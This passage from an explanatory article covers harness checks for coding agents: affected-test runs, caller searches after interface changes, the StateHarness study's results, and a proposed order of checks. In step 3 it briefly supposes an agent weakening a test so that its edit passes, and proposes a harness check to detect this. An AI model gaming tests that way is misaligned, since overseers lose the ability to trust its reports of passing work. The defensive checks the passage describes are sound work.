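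With GPT-5.1, adding this step to a loop that otherwise reported only running times raised the share of correct patches from 91.2 to 96.1 percent on the first benchmark and from 80 to 93 percent on the second. The first gain is five tasks out of 102, so it could be chance. The second is larger, but correctness on that benchmark is checked with existing tests, which probably overlap with those whose failures the agent had already been shown. On the first benchmark, the share of patches that matched an expert's speed fell from 33.3 to 24.5 percent, apparently because the test results made the agent more cautious.

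This is better evidence than TDAD's for running affected tests, although the tasks are unusual. They involve making code faster, so any change in its results is a fault. Bug fixes change some results on purpose, which means somebody has to decide which failing tests are out of date.

### Following up a changed interface

Tests expose a broken caller only if they run it, so a changed interface also needs a search for its callers. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) examined 864 model-written refactorings by type of change, and 231 of them altered a signature (a method's name, inputs or declared output) that other code could use. Most of the 106 refactorings that affected callers affected only a few. Twenty-eight affected one caller, but 17 affected between 21 and 50.

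Agents often update some of the affected code and miss the rest. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes an upgrade to a GitLab library that changed the type of its ID numbers. Codex and Copilot, both using GPT-5.5, updated part of the code that used the library but missed a helper function that still converted the numbers back to the old type.

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a search to Claude Code that runs before the agent changes a signature, deletes a source file, or replaces a whole file in a way that changes or removes definitions. The search looks for callers, tests and documents that may need an update. In the paper's example, a function that loads settings gains a required parameter for the text encoding. The search returns a service and a command-line program that call the function, a test, and an example in the documentation.

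The agent checks each place and keeps notes on it. Before finishing, it should either update the place or record why no change is needed, but nothing enforces this, so the agent can stop with a warning unresolved.

The search normally ignores edits that change only a function's body, so it would report nothing when the shop's rounding rule changes, and docs/prices.md could remain out of date. It might also miss a more serious case. If to_cents started returning the currency along with the amount, every caller would need an edit, but in Python the line that declares the function could stay the same.

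Zou and colleagues compared the full system with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both. The table combines results from a refactoring benchmark and a benchmark of successive bug fixes.

| Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Refactoring: checks on imports passed | 82.7% | 94.4% |
| Refactoring: checks on callers passed | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Refactoring: checks on documents passed | 90.9% | 100% |
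| Bug fixing: issues resolved | 35.1% | 39.5% |
| Bug fixing: previously passing tests broken | 16 | 23 |

Besides the search, StateHarness keeps notes on the task, reminds the agent about them and sometimes starts a separate session to diagnose a lack of progress. Zou and colleagues did not test the system without the search, so these other parts may have caused the gains on imports and documents. There is reason to doubt that the search caused them, because finding callers is one of its main purposes and the score on callers did not change.

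The rise in broken tests shows that better follow-up does not replace testing. In one task from sqlglot, a library that translates database queries, both systems began with a broad change to shared parsing code. Claude Code stopped after the tests for the database named in the issue passed, leaving ten other tests broken. StateHarness had its agent rerun the tests that covered the modified files. A test for a different database failed, so the agent replaced the broad change with a narrower one that broke no tests.

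### An order of checks for a finished run

A harness can start with the quickest checks and go on to those that need more computation or a person's time.

1. **Files outside the limit.** The harness compares the final diff with the permitted set, including any files added during the run. It settles these flags before testing, because removing an unneeded edit changes what there is to test.

2. **Changed interfaces.** The harness compares the functions in each edited file before and after the run, including their names, inputs and default values, and as far as possible what they return. If the task did not require a change, as with the default values of fib, the agent should undo it. Otherwise it should update each caller or record why the caller can stay as it is. A caller outside the permitted set needs a request to widen the limit.

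3. **Affected tests.** The harness runs the tests that the edit may affect and gives the agent the names of those that used to pass and now fail. If the agent edited a test, the harness should run the old version too and show a person any difference in the results. In the shop, the old invoice test should fail because it expects a total under the old rounding rule. In another task, the same pattern could mean that the agent weakened a test to make it pass. For a module that almost everything uses, the affected tests may be most of the suite, and a cut-off by distance like Google's can shorten the run.

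4. **Dependents that no test covers.** The harness lists the code that depends on the edit but that none of these tests ran. Passing tests reveal nothing about this code, a gap that Assay's merge check does not measure either. In one week of Daikon's history, Ren and colleagues found 212 atomic changes that affected no test at all. In the shop, the cart and invoice tests run money.py, cart.py and invoice.py, which leaves api.py and report.py. The agent can write a test for the prices that api.py returns, and a person can compare a few sales reports from before and after the edit. Another language model is a poor substitute for that person, because the ten models that Cuadron and Gupta asked to review finished code judged it correctly only 53 percent of the time.
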